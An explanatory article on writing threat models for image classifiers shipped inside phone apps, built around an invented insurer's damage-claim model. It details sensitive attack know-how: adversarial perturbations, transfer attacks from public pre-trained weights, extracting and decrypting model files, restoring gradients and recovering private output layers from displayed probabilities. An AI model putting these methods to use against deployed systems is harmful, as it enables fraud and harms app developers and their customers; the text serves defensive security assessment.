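# Threat models for machine-learning models on users' devices: attackers who hold the deployed weights and attackers who hold only the public pre-trained weights

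## The parts of a threat model for a model on a user's device

An on-device model is a machine-learning model that runs on a phone or other client device instead of on its developer's servers. Phones use such models to filter text messages, recognise faces and assess photographs of skin. Developers like them because they respond quickly, work without a network connection and keep the user's data on the device. However, everyone who installs an app with such a model receives a copy of the model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

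A threat model is a written statement of the attacker a system has to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the conditions under which a defence is meant to be secure and the exact guarantee the defence gives under them, and counts it as part of the defence. Writing one for an on-device model requires some knowledge of how the model's input leads to a consequence, where its weights came from and how people build inputs that fool models. The running example is an invented car insurer.

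### From the photo to the payment

The insurer's phone app handles small claims. A customer photographs the damage or picks a photo from the phone's gallery, and a model inside the app assigns one of four labels: no damage, scratch, dent or severe damage. The app sends the photo and the label to the insurer's server. The server rejects "no damage" claims, pays a fixed sum for a scratch and a larger one for a dent without human review, and sends severe damage claims to a human assessor.

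The photo goes through several stages between the camera and the payment. Preprocessing code first shrinks it and rescales its colour values into the array of numbers that the model expects. MobileNetV2, for example, is a small image classifier that Google offers as a sample in the documentation for LiteRT, its software for running models on devices. MobileNetV2 expects three colour channels of 224 by 224 values, or 150,528 numbers. The model is a file in the app package that holds the network's structure and weights. A runtime (LiteRT, in this case) loads the file and does the arithmetic on the phone's main processor, graphics chip or neural accelerator. The model outputs one score per label, and the app picks the label with the highest score.

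*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of machine-learning security, extends the pipeline one stage further, to the external system or person that acts on the output. At this last stage, the downstream system, here the payment server, a wrong label causes a loss. Downstream systems often accept the label without checking it. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), a study of the models built into Apple's operating systems, reports that these models take in untrusted messages and media while other components treat their outputs as ground truth.

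An attacker can alter the photo, tamper with the model file, or forge the label on its way to the server. If the server accepts any label it receives, forgery is by far the easiest attack, and no improvement to the model will prevent it. The example therefore assumes that the server accepts results only from a genuine, unmodified copy of the app, so the attacker has to alter the photo. Anyone reviewing a real system should check that assumption before assessing the model.

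### Pre-training and fine-tuning

The insurer started with a pre-trained model. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. Pre-training sets the weights of all the layers on a large general dataset, such as millions of everyday photographs in a thousand categories. The layers near the input then compute general visual features, such as edges and textures, that are as useful for photos of car doors as for photos of dogs. The insurer downloaded such a model (the public parent model), replaced its output layer, which produced a thousand scores, with a new one that produces four, and trained the result on its own claims photos.

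Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, describe the procedure in general terms. The developer copies the first N − 1 layers of an N-layer parent model and adds a new output layer. The developer then freezes the first F layers, so that training cannot change them, and trains the rest. With F = N − 1, training changes only the new output layer, which suits a small dataset and a task close to the original one. A smaller F lets the upper copied layers adapt as well, and tends to work better when the task is less similar to the original and data is plentiful. Huang and Chen use the word "fine-tuning" only for this second case, but here it covers both.

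Freezing the pre-trained layers leaves very little of the new model private. When Huang and Chen built a model from MobileNetV2 and froze all 154 layers of the base, about 98.7% of the new model's layers were identical to the public ones.

Small developers have good reason to fine-tune public pre-trained models. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) attributes the practice to the cost of training a new model from scratch, which remains high even where software frameworks have made deployment easy. Labelled data is also scarce, and fine-tuning can work with very little of it. The experiments in *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) train new output layers on between 10 and 40 examples. The practice was widespread when Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) collected 267 models from Android apps for *Robustness of on-device Models*.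 After they set aside 182 identical copies, 61% of the remaining models were more than 80% similar in structure to models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public repository.

Before release, the developer converts the trained model to a compact mobile format, often storing the weights at lower precision. The resulting file is the shipped model. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a file in the TensorFlow Lite format (now called LiteRT) is read-only and can compute outputs but cannot be trained further. This restriction also hinders attackers, because the standard method of fooling a model uses the same gradient calculations as training.

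### Adversarial examples

Write f for the model, x for the photo, y for its correct label and L(f(x), y) for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output misses y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the photo so that the loss goes up:

x' = x + δ, with δ chosen to make L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

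If the model gets x' wrong, x' is an adversarial example. The bound ε is the perturbation budget, and the bars stand for some measure of the size of δ. A common choice, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4 on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may change every value in the photo by up to 4 steps. Another choice, ℓ2, is the straight-line distance between the two photos. Carlini and colleagues explain that the budget is there because a small change should leave the true label as it was, so a different answer from the model is plainly an error.

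To find δ, the attacker computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each of the 150,528 input numbers rises. Training computes gradients for the weights, and carrying the same calculation one step further back gives the gradient for the input. The attacker then raises every value whose gradient is positive and lowers every value whose gradient is negative, each by the full ε. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which Papernot and colleagues write as x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Each of the 150,528 terms may be tiny, but all of them raise the loss, so a change too faint for a person to notice can change the label. Stronger methods take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping every value within ε of the original.

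The attack in the formula is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and chooses δ to lower L(f(x + δ), t) instead. In the insurance example, a customer with a scratched door profits only from the label "dent", because "no damage" forfeits the claim and "severe damage" brings in a human assessor. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model outputs the label the attacker wanted. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, but untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) points out that robustness to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim, because it rules out every wrong label at once.

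### Surrogates and transfer

Computing a gradient requires a model's weights. An attacker who lacks the target's weights can compute δ on another model, called a surrogate, and submit the altered photo to the target. If the photo fools the target too, the adversarial example has transferred. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual version in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full knowledge of its weights, and uses the resulting adversarial examples against the target. Several of the papers NIST surveys attribute transfer to similarity between models, whose boundaries between labels tend to overlap.

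An attacker can use the public parent of a fine-tuned model as a surrogate instead of training one. The insurer's new output layer takes as its input the features that the copied layers compute. If those layers stayed frozen during fine-tuning, a perturbation that scrambles the features in the public model scrambles them identically in the shipped one, and the output layer receives the scrambled features. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) studies attacks that use only the public feature extractor, and calls them "backbone attacks". *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) raises the same concern about models that read brain-wave recordings, because further training may preserve part of what the public model learned. Keeping the tuned weights private therefore does not necessarily stop an attack. Many private models can also be built on the same public model, and they then share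 the weakness.

How much of this carries over to a given product has to be measured. Fine-tuning that changes many layers moves the features away from those of the pre-trained model. An attacker who has never seen the new output layer should also find it easier to cause some error than to make the model output "dent" in particular.

### Who would attack the insurer

The most likely attacker is a customer who has a real scratch and wants to claim for a dent. That customer gains one payout and probably has no technical skill. A dishonest repair garage, or a fraud ring that files claims through many accounts, can spread the cost of developing an attack over hundreds of payouts, so these attackers are the most likely to hire someone who can compute gradients. A rival insurer might want the model itself and have no interest in fooling it.

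The insurer bears the first loss, and honest customers bear some of it later through their premiums. The defence can also harm honest claimants, a concern that O'Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reports from the head of investigations at a British claims firm. A filter that rejects suspicious photos will reject some real ones, and the people who sent them wait for money they are owed.

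### Goal, knowledge, capabilities and limits

Carlini and colleagues build a threat model from the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and place the limits on the attacker under capabilities. Giving the limits a separate heading is safer because they are easy to omit.

A threat model should describe the attacker's goal as the output the attacker wants and its consequence. For the insurer, "a photo of a scratch gets the label 'dent', and the server pays the higher sum" is specific enough to test, while "misclassification" is too vague. NIST sorts goals into violations of integrity (wrong outputs), availability (a service that stops working) and privacy, in which it includes theft of the model. The garage's goal and the rival insurer's goal belong to different categories, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other.

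A threat model specifies the attacker's knowledge of the model and access to it. A white-box attacker knows the shipped model's architecture and weights and, under the strict definition, its defence. A black-box attacker has no weights and can at most send inputs and see outputs. A public-weights attacker falls between the two, with the weights of the public pre-trained model but not those of the fine-tuned model built from it. Researchers use the term "grey-box" for this and several other intermediate positions.

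An attacker's capabilities are what the attacker can access, and how often. In *SoK*, their survey of attacks on mobile models, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call control over the input a strong and rather impractical assumption, because the phone's user normally decides what goes into the model. That objection is fair when the attacker and the user are different people, as when someone wants to mislead a stranger's skin-cancer app. It doesn't apply to the insurance claimant, who is both attacker and user. The claimant also owns the phone and, if the app displays its label before submission, can try many photos without the insurer's server recording any of the attempts.

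The gallery option also matters, because it lets a customer submit a file whose pixels a program has edited. If the insurer removed that option, the attacker would have to put the perturbation on the car or on a print held up to the camera, and the perturbation would have to survive the lens, the lighting and the resizing. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and judged that physical attacks take much more effort, though they remain possible.

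The limits on the attacker include the perturbation budget, the number of attempts, the computing power, and the need to get past anyone who looks at the photo. Without limits no defence can succeed, because a customer could photograph a neighbour's dented car and the model would be correct to answer "dent". Such crude fraud is not rare. Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) describes doctored photos and invented paperwork as "a few taps away", and Evtimov and colleagues found unsophisticated attacks more probable than adversarial examples in the systems they studied. The insurer's threat model should list such frauds and assign them to some other control, because a more robust classifier will not catch them.

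### What "robust" leaves out

In most research, as Evtimov and colleagues describe it, "robust" means that a network still classifies a certain share of test inputs correctly after an attacker has altered them within a distance ε. That settles some of the four parts and leaves the rest to the reader's imagination. Suppose two suppliers each tell the insurer that their model is robust, and each has tested against a different attacker:

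| | Supplier A's attacker | Supplier B's attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | "Dent" for a photo of a scratch |
| Knowledge | Weights of the public parent model | Weights of the shipped model, and its defence |
| Capabilities | Edits the pixels of a gallery photo | Edits the pixels, and tests photos on a phone first |
| Limits | No colour value moves by more than 4 of 255; one attempt | Any change an assessor would overlook; unlimited attempts before submission |

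Neither result implies the other. Supplier A's model has to avoid more kinds of error, but under attack from a much weaker attacker. Supplier B's model may switch to "no damage" at the slightest disturbance and still pass its test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in robots and vehicles, gives the general rule that attack success rates (the share of attempts that reach the stated goal) cannot be compared directly across threat models or objectives.

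A claim of robustness applies only to the measure of distance it specifies. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence that is claimed to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in ℓ2, and an attack that beats it with ℓ∞ changes below 0.1. On a 224-by-224 colour photo with values between 0 and 1, moving every value by 0.1 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 39, some 26 times the claimed limit. Carlini and colleagues would call such an attack useful research, and possibly a sign that the defence has little practical value, but not a break, because the claim didn't cover it. If a supplier says only that a model is "robust", the claim is too vague for any attack to disprove.

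## Finding out what an attacker can recover from the device

Supplier B assumed that the attacker holds the shipped model's weights, and supplier A assumed that the attacker holds only the public pre-trained weights. A developer can largely determine which assumption fits a given app by examining the app as an outsider would.

A white-box attacker has to reach the model file, read its weights and compute gradients from them. An obstacle at one step does not necessarily mean there is one at the others. For example, an attacker can easily reach an encrypted file in an app package but can't read it until it is decrypted. An unencrypted LiteRT file is easy to read, but the runtime that loads it on the phone has no function for computing gradients.

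### The attacker's own phone

Attackers can normally do this work on a phone they own. One copy of the app is enough, because every customer normally receives the same weights. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who installs the app on an emulator or a rooted phone (one whose owner has full control of the operating system) and takes it apart. The same attacker can act against the victim only by sending altered inputs.

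In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues make the same distinction when they judge which attackers are realistic. An attacker needs nothing unusual to extract a model from their own installation or watch it run on their own modified phone. It is a much stronger assumption that an attacker can observe the model while it runs on another user's phone.

The insurer's check that the app is genuine and unmodified does not protect the weights, because a dishonest garage can study the model on a rooted phone and submit the finished photo from an ordinary one.

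Some research does assume a break-in. *FlexServe* (2026), which concerns language models on phones, describes attackers who compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system, and steal both the model's weights and the user's data while the model runs. An attacker who wants only the weights can get them far more easily by downloading the app from the app store. A break-in makes sense when the victim's phone holds data found on no other phone, such as private messages or weights adapted to that user. A developer who relies on the phone's built-in security to keep the weights secret probably has in mind a thief attacking a customer's phone, although the customer is more likely to be the attacker.

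### Finding the file

An Android app is a package that anyone can download and open like an archive. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* reports that the model is usually in the app's assets folder or raw resources. Common machine-learning frameworks each save models in a recognisable format, so a program can search thousands of packages for model files.

Unusual file names offer little protection. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, checked 100 apps by hand and found 24 that followed no clear naming convention. Their scanner therefore also considered folder names, file sizes and the presence of machine-learning libraries. Of the files it identified as models, 91 in a sample of 100 from Chinese app stores and 97 in a sample of 100 from Google Play were models. Deng and colleagues add that an app must eventually load its model through the framework's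 own functions, whatever the file's name or location.

Some apps download the model after installation, which keeps the package small. The file then reaches the attacker's phone by another route.

### How many developers leave it unprotected

*A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, the earliest large survey, examined 16,500 popular Android apps. According to Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, it yielded 211 models, of which 39.2% were obfuscated and only 19.2% encrypted. Later surveys covered more apps:

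| Survey | Android apps searched | What it counted | Share unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 1,468 apps with on-device machine learning | 41% |
| Deng and colleagues | 62,583 | 245 distinct models | 72% |
| Nayan and colleagues | about 210,000 | about 3,000 distinct models | 34% |
| Nayan and colleagues | the same apps | about 16,500 models, counting every copy | 49% |

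These percentages do not form a trend, because the surveys searched different stores, detected models differently and counted different things. Deng and colleagues, for example, found 960 models in 568 apps. Of the 245 distinct models among them, 177 had no protection, 60 were encrypted and 8 used closed frameworks whose file formats are not public.

The two figures from Nayan and colleagues can be compared because they describe the same apps. Unprotected models make up a larger share when every copy is counted than when each distinct model is counted once, so developers must reuse them more. In the same data, the success rate of plain extraction rose between 2020 and 2023, even though more defences had become available. Nayan and colleagues suggest that most protections work only with one vendor's products, while the few research tools focus on TensorFlow, which accounted for about 7% of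 the models they studied.

Recent papers can repeat old numbers. *NeuroDeX* (2025) still cites the 41% from Sun and colleagues, and *TZ-LLM* (2025), a paper on protecting language models on phones, cites an earlier study for its claim that most mobile apps leave their models completely unprotected. A developer doesn't need the current average, because opening the released app's package shows whether that app's model is protected.

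### Why encrypted models appear in memory

An encrypted file looks like random bytes, so Sun and colleagues detected encryption by measuring each file's entropy, which is at most 8 bits per byte. The encrypted files in their sample had entropy close to 8, while unencrypted models typically fell between 3.5 and 7.5.

Ordinary phone software cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the app decrypts the model before running it. The plain weights then sit in the phone's working memory, where someone who controls the phone can read them. Adding layers of encryption does not prevent this, because the app has to remove them all. Sun and colleagues found plain models in memory even where the developers had encrypted the file several times. Some apps include the decryption key in the same package as the model, so an attacker can decrypt the model without reading memory. The main exception is running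 the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of the processor that can keep the plain weights away from the rest of the phone.

Sun and colleagues report that deliberately simple methods succeeded against 66% of the apps that protected their models. They also report that the 18 distinct models they recovered from memory were used in 347 apps, 43% of all the apps with protected models. The 43% figure is safer to quote because its denominator is clear.

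Reading a model from memory is much less routine than opening an app's package. Nayan and colleagues tried the same extraction tool on 10 randomly chosen encrypted models and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps did not allow the necessary modifications or never ran the model during the test. Others required a phone number from a particular country or, for banking apps, a local bank account. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory.

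These failures show that large-scale extraction is hard for outsiders, but they are weaker evidence that extraction is hard for a customer with a reason to attack one app. The insurer's claimant, for example, already has an account and can run the model by photographing a car.

Many protections also have a different purpose from the insurer's. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the proposed defences concern intellectual property. About a third of the attack papers were about adversarial attacks, but no defence paper addressed them. Encryption that stops a rival from copying thousands of models cheaply may still let a determined fraudster recover the weights of one.

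### Closed formats and compiled models

A model can also be hard to read because no public software can parse its format. Only 8 of the 245 models in the survey by Deng and colleagues had such a format. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 428 of 800 distinct models from about 15,000 apps used frameworks not classed as open source. Two suppliers, ByteDance's Volcengine and SenseTime, accounted for 320 of the 428. The apps came from five stores, most of them Chinese, which may explain much of the difference between the two surveys.

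A closed format makes the attacker's work harder, but when many apps use the same supplier, the attacker can reuse that work across them. A developer who buys a model should therefore ask the supplier how it protects the weights and which other apps contain them.

Other developers compile the model into the app's executable code, so no separate model file remains. Sun and colleagues consider this a way to make recovering the model difficult, though not impossible. *NeuroDeX* is part of a line of research on decompiling such programs, which means reconstructing the network from the machine code.

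An attacker can run a model without being able to read it. *NeuroDeX* describes an earlier tool, DeMistify, that extracts models together with the app code that uses them, and ran 82.73% of the models. The weights stay hidden, so the attacker has only black-box access, but can make as many private attempts as time on the phone allows.

### Structure without weights on the iPhone

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, collected 2,907 iPhone apps up to September 2022 and found 1,883 working models in 334 of them. They could obtain the structure of the models that used Core ML, Apple's framework, but not the trained weights, which Core ML protected separately and did not make available to third parties. They therefore classed these models as grey-box, between a readable model and a closed one.

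Hu and colleagues then attacked ten selected Core ML models and succeeded 75% of the time on average. According to a survey by Huang and colleagues, the attack used the Android version of the same app as a stand-in. Ten selected models are too few to estimate a success rate for iPhone apps in general. Hu and colleagues also found that developers regularly use different models on the two platforms, so the Android version may not match. When it does match, an attacker who can extract the weights from the Android app also has the iPhone app's weights.

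### Gradients from an inference-only file

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* that many people regarded readable mobile models as black boxes because TensorFlow Lite returns neither gradients nor the values inside the network. Earlier attacks therefore relied on surrogate models.

This restriction comes from the runtime. The gradient depends only on the function the network computes, and the file specifies that function by listing the operations, their order and their weights. Any program that can represent the same operations can compute the gradient by working backwards through the layers. Conversion to a mobile format removes some settings, such as how far a filter moves between positions in an image, but Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker can work out many of them from the sizes of a layer's weights, inputs and outputs.

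Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on 244 TensorFlow Lite models from 173,905 Google Play apps. Existing conversion software turned only 16 of them (6.6%) into models that support gradients. The others failed because of incompatibilities, such as integer data types and phone-specific operations that the training software did not support. Their tool, REOM, corrects these errors and converted 92.6% of the models. In most cases, the converted model's outputs differed from the original's by a normalised ℓ2 distance of less than 0.001.

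Attacks that used the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, with perturbations one hundredth the size of those in earlier attacks through surrogate models, which succeeded 10.23% of the time. The 10.23% rate depends on how closely those surrogates resembled their targets, so it doesn't generalize to all attackers without the weights. The 89.03% rate is more relevant to a developer whose model file attackers can read.

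### Knowing what goes in and what comes out

Gradients are of little use to an attacker who prepares the model's inputs incorrectly. The model file may not record whether the app crops the photo first, how it scales the colours or what each output means. In one app that Wu and colleagues examined, the model gave the wrong result when they resized the image to 256 by 256 pixels, because the app resizes it to 300 by 300. Another app arranged the colour channels in an unusual order.

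This missing information, more than any protection of the weights, limited the attacks that Deng and colleagues tried in 2022. Existing attack methods worked directly on only 16 of their 245 models (6.53%), although 177 were unprotected. After the researchers recovered the input and output formats, attacks worked on 116 models (47.35%). The researchers concentrated on image classifiers and object detectors, so they presumably never attacked some of the other 129 models, which should not all be counted as robust.

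An attacker can recover the formats because the app contains the code that prepares the input and interprets the output. Wu and colleagues built a tool that reconstructs this code and a version of the model that supports gradients, taking a median of 17 seconds per model on a desktop computer. They presented it as a way for app stores to test the models they distribute, and published a later version as *TIM* (2024).

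In the 2022 experiments, the tool handled 100 distinct commercial models, with 20 test images for each. At a perturbation budget of 8 (presumably out of 255 colour steps), 56 of the models met the study's definition of a robustness problem, as did 78 at a budget of 16. A classifier met the definition if the attack changed the label on more than 60% of the images, but only 11 of the 100 models were classifiers. More than half restyled pictures, and for those the test measured how much the attack changed the output image. The 56% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to the insurer's model. The reconstruction is the more useful result, since it shows that an attacker can obtain the gradients even when the model is in an inference-only format and its preprocessing is undocumented.

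### One weight in 8 bits

Developers often store each weight as an 8-bit integer to save space, a conversion called quantization. The approximate weight is

w ≈ s(q − z),

where q is the stored integer, s is the scale (the size of one integer step) and z is the zero point (the integer that stands for zero).

Suppose the weights in one layer run from −0.5 to 0.775, and the available integers run from −128 to 127. That is 255 steps across a range of 1.275, so s = 0.005. The lowest weight has to correspond to −128, which gives z = −28. A weight of 0.3172 then becomes

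q = round(0.3172 / 0.005 − 28) = round(35.44) = 35.

The file contains the 35, and it also contains s and z, because the runtime needs them. Anyone who reads the file can calculate

0.005 × (35 + 28) = 0.315.

The result differs from the original weight by 0.0022, and no weight within the range can be off by more than half a step, or 0.0025. The phone works from the same stored 35, so an attacker trying to fool the shipped model needs 0.315 rather than the 0.3172 on the developer's server.

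Quantization interferes with computing gradients because rounding turns a smooth function into a step function, which is flat almost everywhere. An attacker can avoid this problem by recovering the weights as described above and doing the arithmetic in floating point. Deng and colleagues found that attacks on quantized models generally succeeded 5 to 10% less often than attacks on the unquantized versions. That difference is too small to justify assuming that the attacker lacks the weights.

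System components are open to the same kind of attack as apps. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) recovered an image-filtering model from an Android service and fooled it with altered images.

### Is the model white-box?

The developer should answer these questions about the released app from the position of someone who owns the phone and has a genuine account. If the developer doesn't know the answer to one of questions 2 to 5, it is safer to assume the answer is yes.

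1. **Does the model run on the phone?** If it runs only on a server, the attacker cannot recover the weights from the device, and the model is not white-box on this evidence. Otherwise, continue.
2. **Are there plain weights in the app package or in a file that the app downloads?** If so, go to question 4.
3. **Do decrypted weights enter the phone's ordinary memory when the model runs?** If they do, go to question 4. If they stay inside a TEE, go to question 5.
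4. **Can any available software read or convert the format?** If it can, the model is white-box, even if the format is inference-only and the weights are 8-bit integers. The insurer's plain LiteRT file gets its verdict here. If no software can, continue.
5. **Are the same weights available in readable form elsewhere?** Places to check include the Android version of an iPhone app, earlier releases, and other apps from the same supplier. If they are, the model is white-box. If they aren't, the threat model can assume an attacker without the shipped weights, but it should still list what that attacker has, such as the model's structure, unlimited private trials or the public parent model.

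## Stating what the attacker knows: white-box, grey-box and black-box

A threat model has to state what an attacker who cannot get the shipped weights still knows or can access. Most papers do this by labelling the attack white-box, grey-box or black-box. NIST's 2025 taxonomy has a section on attacker knowledge, and Vassilev, its lead author, uses these three categories in slides on the subject. The meanings of "white-box" and "black-box" are fairly stable, but "grey-box" covers everything between them, and researchers have used it for attackers who have very little in common.

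The taxonomy's chapter on evasion (fooling a trained model with altered inputs) has separate sections for white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transfer. An attack computed on a public parent model fits most naturally under transfer, but that heading describes a method and does not specify what the attacker knew.

### Four attackers called grey-box

In some papers, a grey-box attacker knows the model's weights but not its defence. In *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (Vacanti and Van Looveren, 2020), this attacker knows the classifier's architecture, weights and gradients but nothing about the defence around it. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) uses the term in the same way. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who does not even know that a defence exists.

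Other papers reverse this, so that the attacker knows the defence but lacks some weights, either the network's or the defence's. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (Sivamani, 2019) lists a grey-box variant in which the attacker knows the defence but not the network's architecture or weights. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), which proposed a grey-box threat model for this field, assumes that the attacker knows the classifier completely and everything about the defence except its learned weights.

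Huang and Chen extracted models from Android apps and could read both structure and weights. They called the attack grey-box, and the access "partial white-box", because the mobile format does not support gradient calculation. Zhou and colleagues have since shown how to restore gradients for most such files, so this attacker is now a white-box attacker with some extra work to do.

Finally, the public-weights attacker has only the public parent's weights. Prabhu and Whaley use "grey-box" in the title of a paper on transfer learning, which *Headless Horseman* (2020) cites in its study of attacks on fine-tuned models. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) describes the same position, without the label, as white-box access to a public "teacher" model and black-box access to the "student" built from it.

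Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, call any transfer attack grey-box, however much the attacker's model differs from the target. Papers also use "black-box" inconsistently. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) applies it to an attacker who computes adversarial examples for the unprotected model without knowing about the defence, which is very close to what Vacanti and Van Looveren mean by grey-box.

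Some papers describe these attackers differently from the sources they cite. Machado and colleagues credit the grey-box scenario to Meng and Chen, but their attacker knows nothing about the defence, while Meng and Chen's knows nearly everything about it. Sivamani credits Carlini and Wagner with a limited-knowledge attacker who is unaware of the defence. But in Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), that attacker knows which defence is in place and how the defender trained it, and lacks only the trained detector and the exact training data.

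### How one defence passes and fails

Meng and Chen's defence, MagNet, shows how a security claim can depend on what the attacker knows. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They are trained only on ordinary images, so they reconstruct those well and unusual ones badly. MagNet rejects an image if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. Otherwise it gives the classifier the reconstruction, which should have lost most of any perturbation.

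Meng and Chen first computed attacks on the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of MagNet would. This test is grey-box if the term means that the attacker knows the weights but not the defence. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, MagNet correctly classified or rejected more than 99% of the adversarial examples from nine of the ten attacks.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, assumed an attacker who knows how the MagNet defence works but not the weights of its autoencoders, which is one possible meaning of grey-box. They trained 32 autoencoders and searched for perturbations that got past them. The attacks, all targeted, also succeeded against the defender's separately trained autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos. MagNet forced the attacker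 to make somewhat larger changes, raising the average ℓ2 distance from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, but it hardly ever stopped the attack.

Meng and Chen had also tested this kind of attacker, with a much better result. Choosing an autoencoder at random raised accuracy against their strongest attack from 0% to 80%. They expected that an example computed against one autoencoder would seldom fool another, and that an attacker would struggle to fool them all. Carlini and Wagner's attacker had much the same knowledge but used it better. A result for a given level of knowledge therefore depends on how well the tester's attack uses that knowledge.

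Even MagNet's result against an attacker who doesn't know about it depended on which attacks Meng and Chen tried. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that MagNet also fails against such an attacker if the attack limits the sum of the absolute changes to the input (the ℓ1 distance).

Vacanti and Van Looveren's own defence, which also uses an autoencoder, shows a similar spread within a single paper. Their stronger CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 93% of unaltered photos. With the basic version of the defence, it was right on 80 to 82% of photos altered by their two strongest attacks when the attacker did not know about the defence. When the attacker knew all of it, accuracy fell to almost 0. Replacing the attacked autoencoder with an earlier version from the same training run raised accuracy to 68 to 74%.

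That recovery was measured against an attack on a single autoencoder, and Carlini and Wagner's result suggests that an attacker who trained many would do better. The defence's separate detection score still distinguished attacked photos from clean ones better than chance, even when the attacker had full knowledge.

### An inventory instead of a label

The 2021 review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* usefully separates the attacker's knowledge of the model from the attacker's knowledge of the detector. A threat model for a fine-tuned model on a phone needs to list more than these two kinds of knowledge, because the attacker may have only some of the model's weights.

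| Item | White-box attacker | Public-weights attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | The parent's, but not any new layers | No |
| Parent weights | Yes | Yes | No, because the parent is unidentified |
| Fine-tuned weights | Yes | No | No |
| Output layer | Yes | No | No |
| Training data | Yes, to be safe | No, but similar photos | No, but similar photos |
| Fine-tuning recipe | Yes, to be safe | No, but can guess common ones | No |
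| Preprocessing | Yes | The parent's documented version | No |
| Defence | Yes | Yes, except its learned weights | No |
| Secret key | Any key readable on the attacker's own phone | No | No |
| Query access | Unlimited, on a private copy | State the number, and whether labels or scores | State the number, and whether labels or scores |

The entries are defaults, and a developer should change any that do not fit the product. An entry of "To be safe" means that a white-box attacker usually does not need that knowledge, because the weights and preprocessing already determine the model's outputs.

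Anyone can download a public model, so a black-box attacker who doesn't have the parent model's weights only needs to work out which model it is. If most developers of small image classifiers choose among a handful of popular models, the attacker can try each one. The insurer shouldn't rely on the attacker not knowing the parent, particularly if its app includes a licence notice for MobileNetV2, which could identify it.

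The output layer has its own row because it may be the only private part of the model. MobileNetV2 passes 1,280 features to its output layer. If the insurer froze everything else, the only private weights are 4 × 1,280 connection weights and 4 constants, or 5,124 numbers. Anyone can download the remaining weights, which number more than two million.

Query access can expose even those. Suppose that the app displays precise probabilities for all four labels. Write h for the 1,280 features of a photo, wᵢ and bᵢ for the weights and constant of label i, and pᵢ for its displayed probability. For the usual kind of output layer,

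log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + (bᵢ − bⱼ).

The attacker can compute h with the public model, so for each pair of labels the only unknowns are 1,280 differences in weights and one difference in constants. Each new photo gives another linear equation in these unknowns. In principle, 1,281 sufficiently varied photos are enough to solve for all the differences, from which the attacker can compute every label and the gradients an attack needs. An attacker who has the public weights and can make these queries therefore becomes a white-box attacker without opening the model file.

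The calculation fails if fine-tuning changed the copied layers, because h is then wrong. Rounding or unknown preprocessing makes the result less exact. An app that shows only the top label reveals much less per photo, so the threat model should record what the app displays and to how many decimal places.

Queries also help attackers who have no related weights. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) described attacks that used substitute models trained on the answers of two commercial classification systems. With 800 queries, the attacks caused error rates of 96.19% on Amazon's system and 88.94% on Google's.

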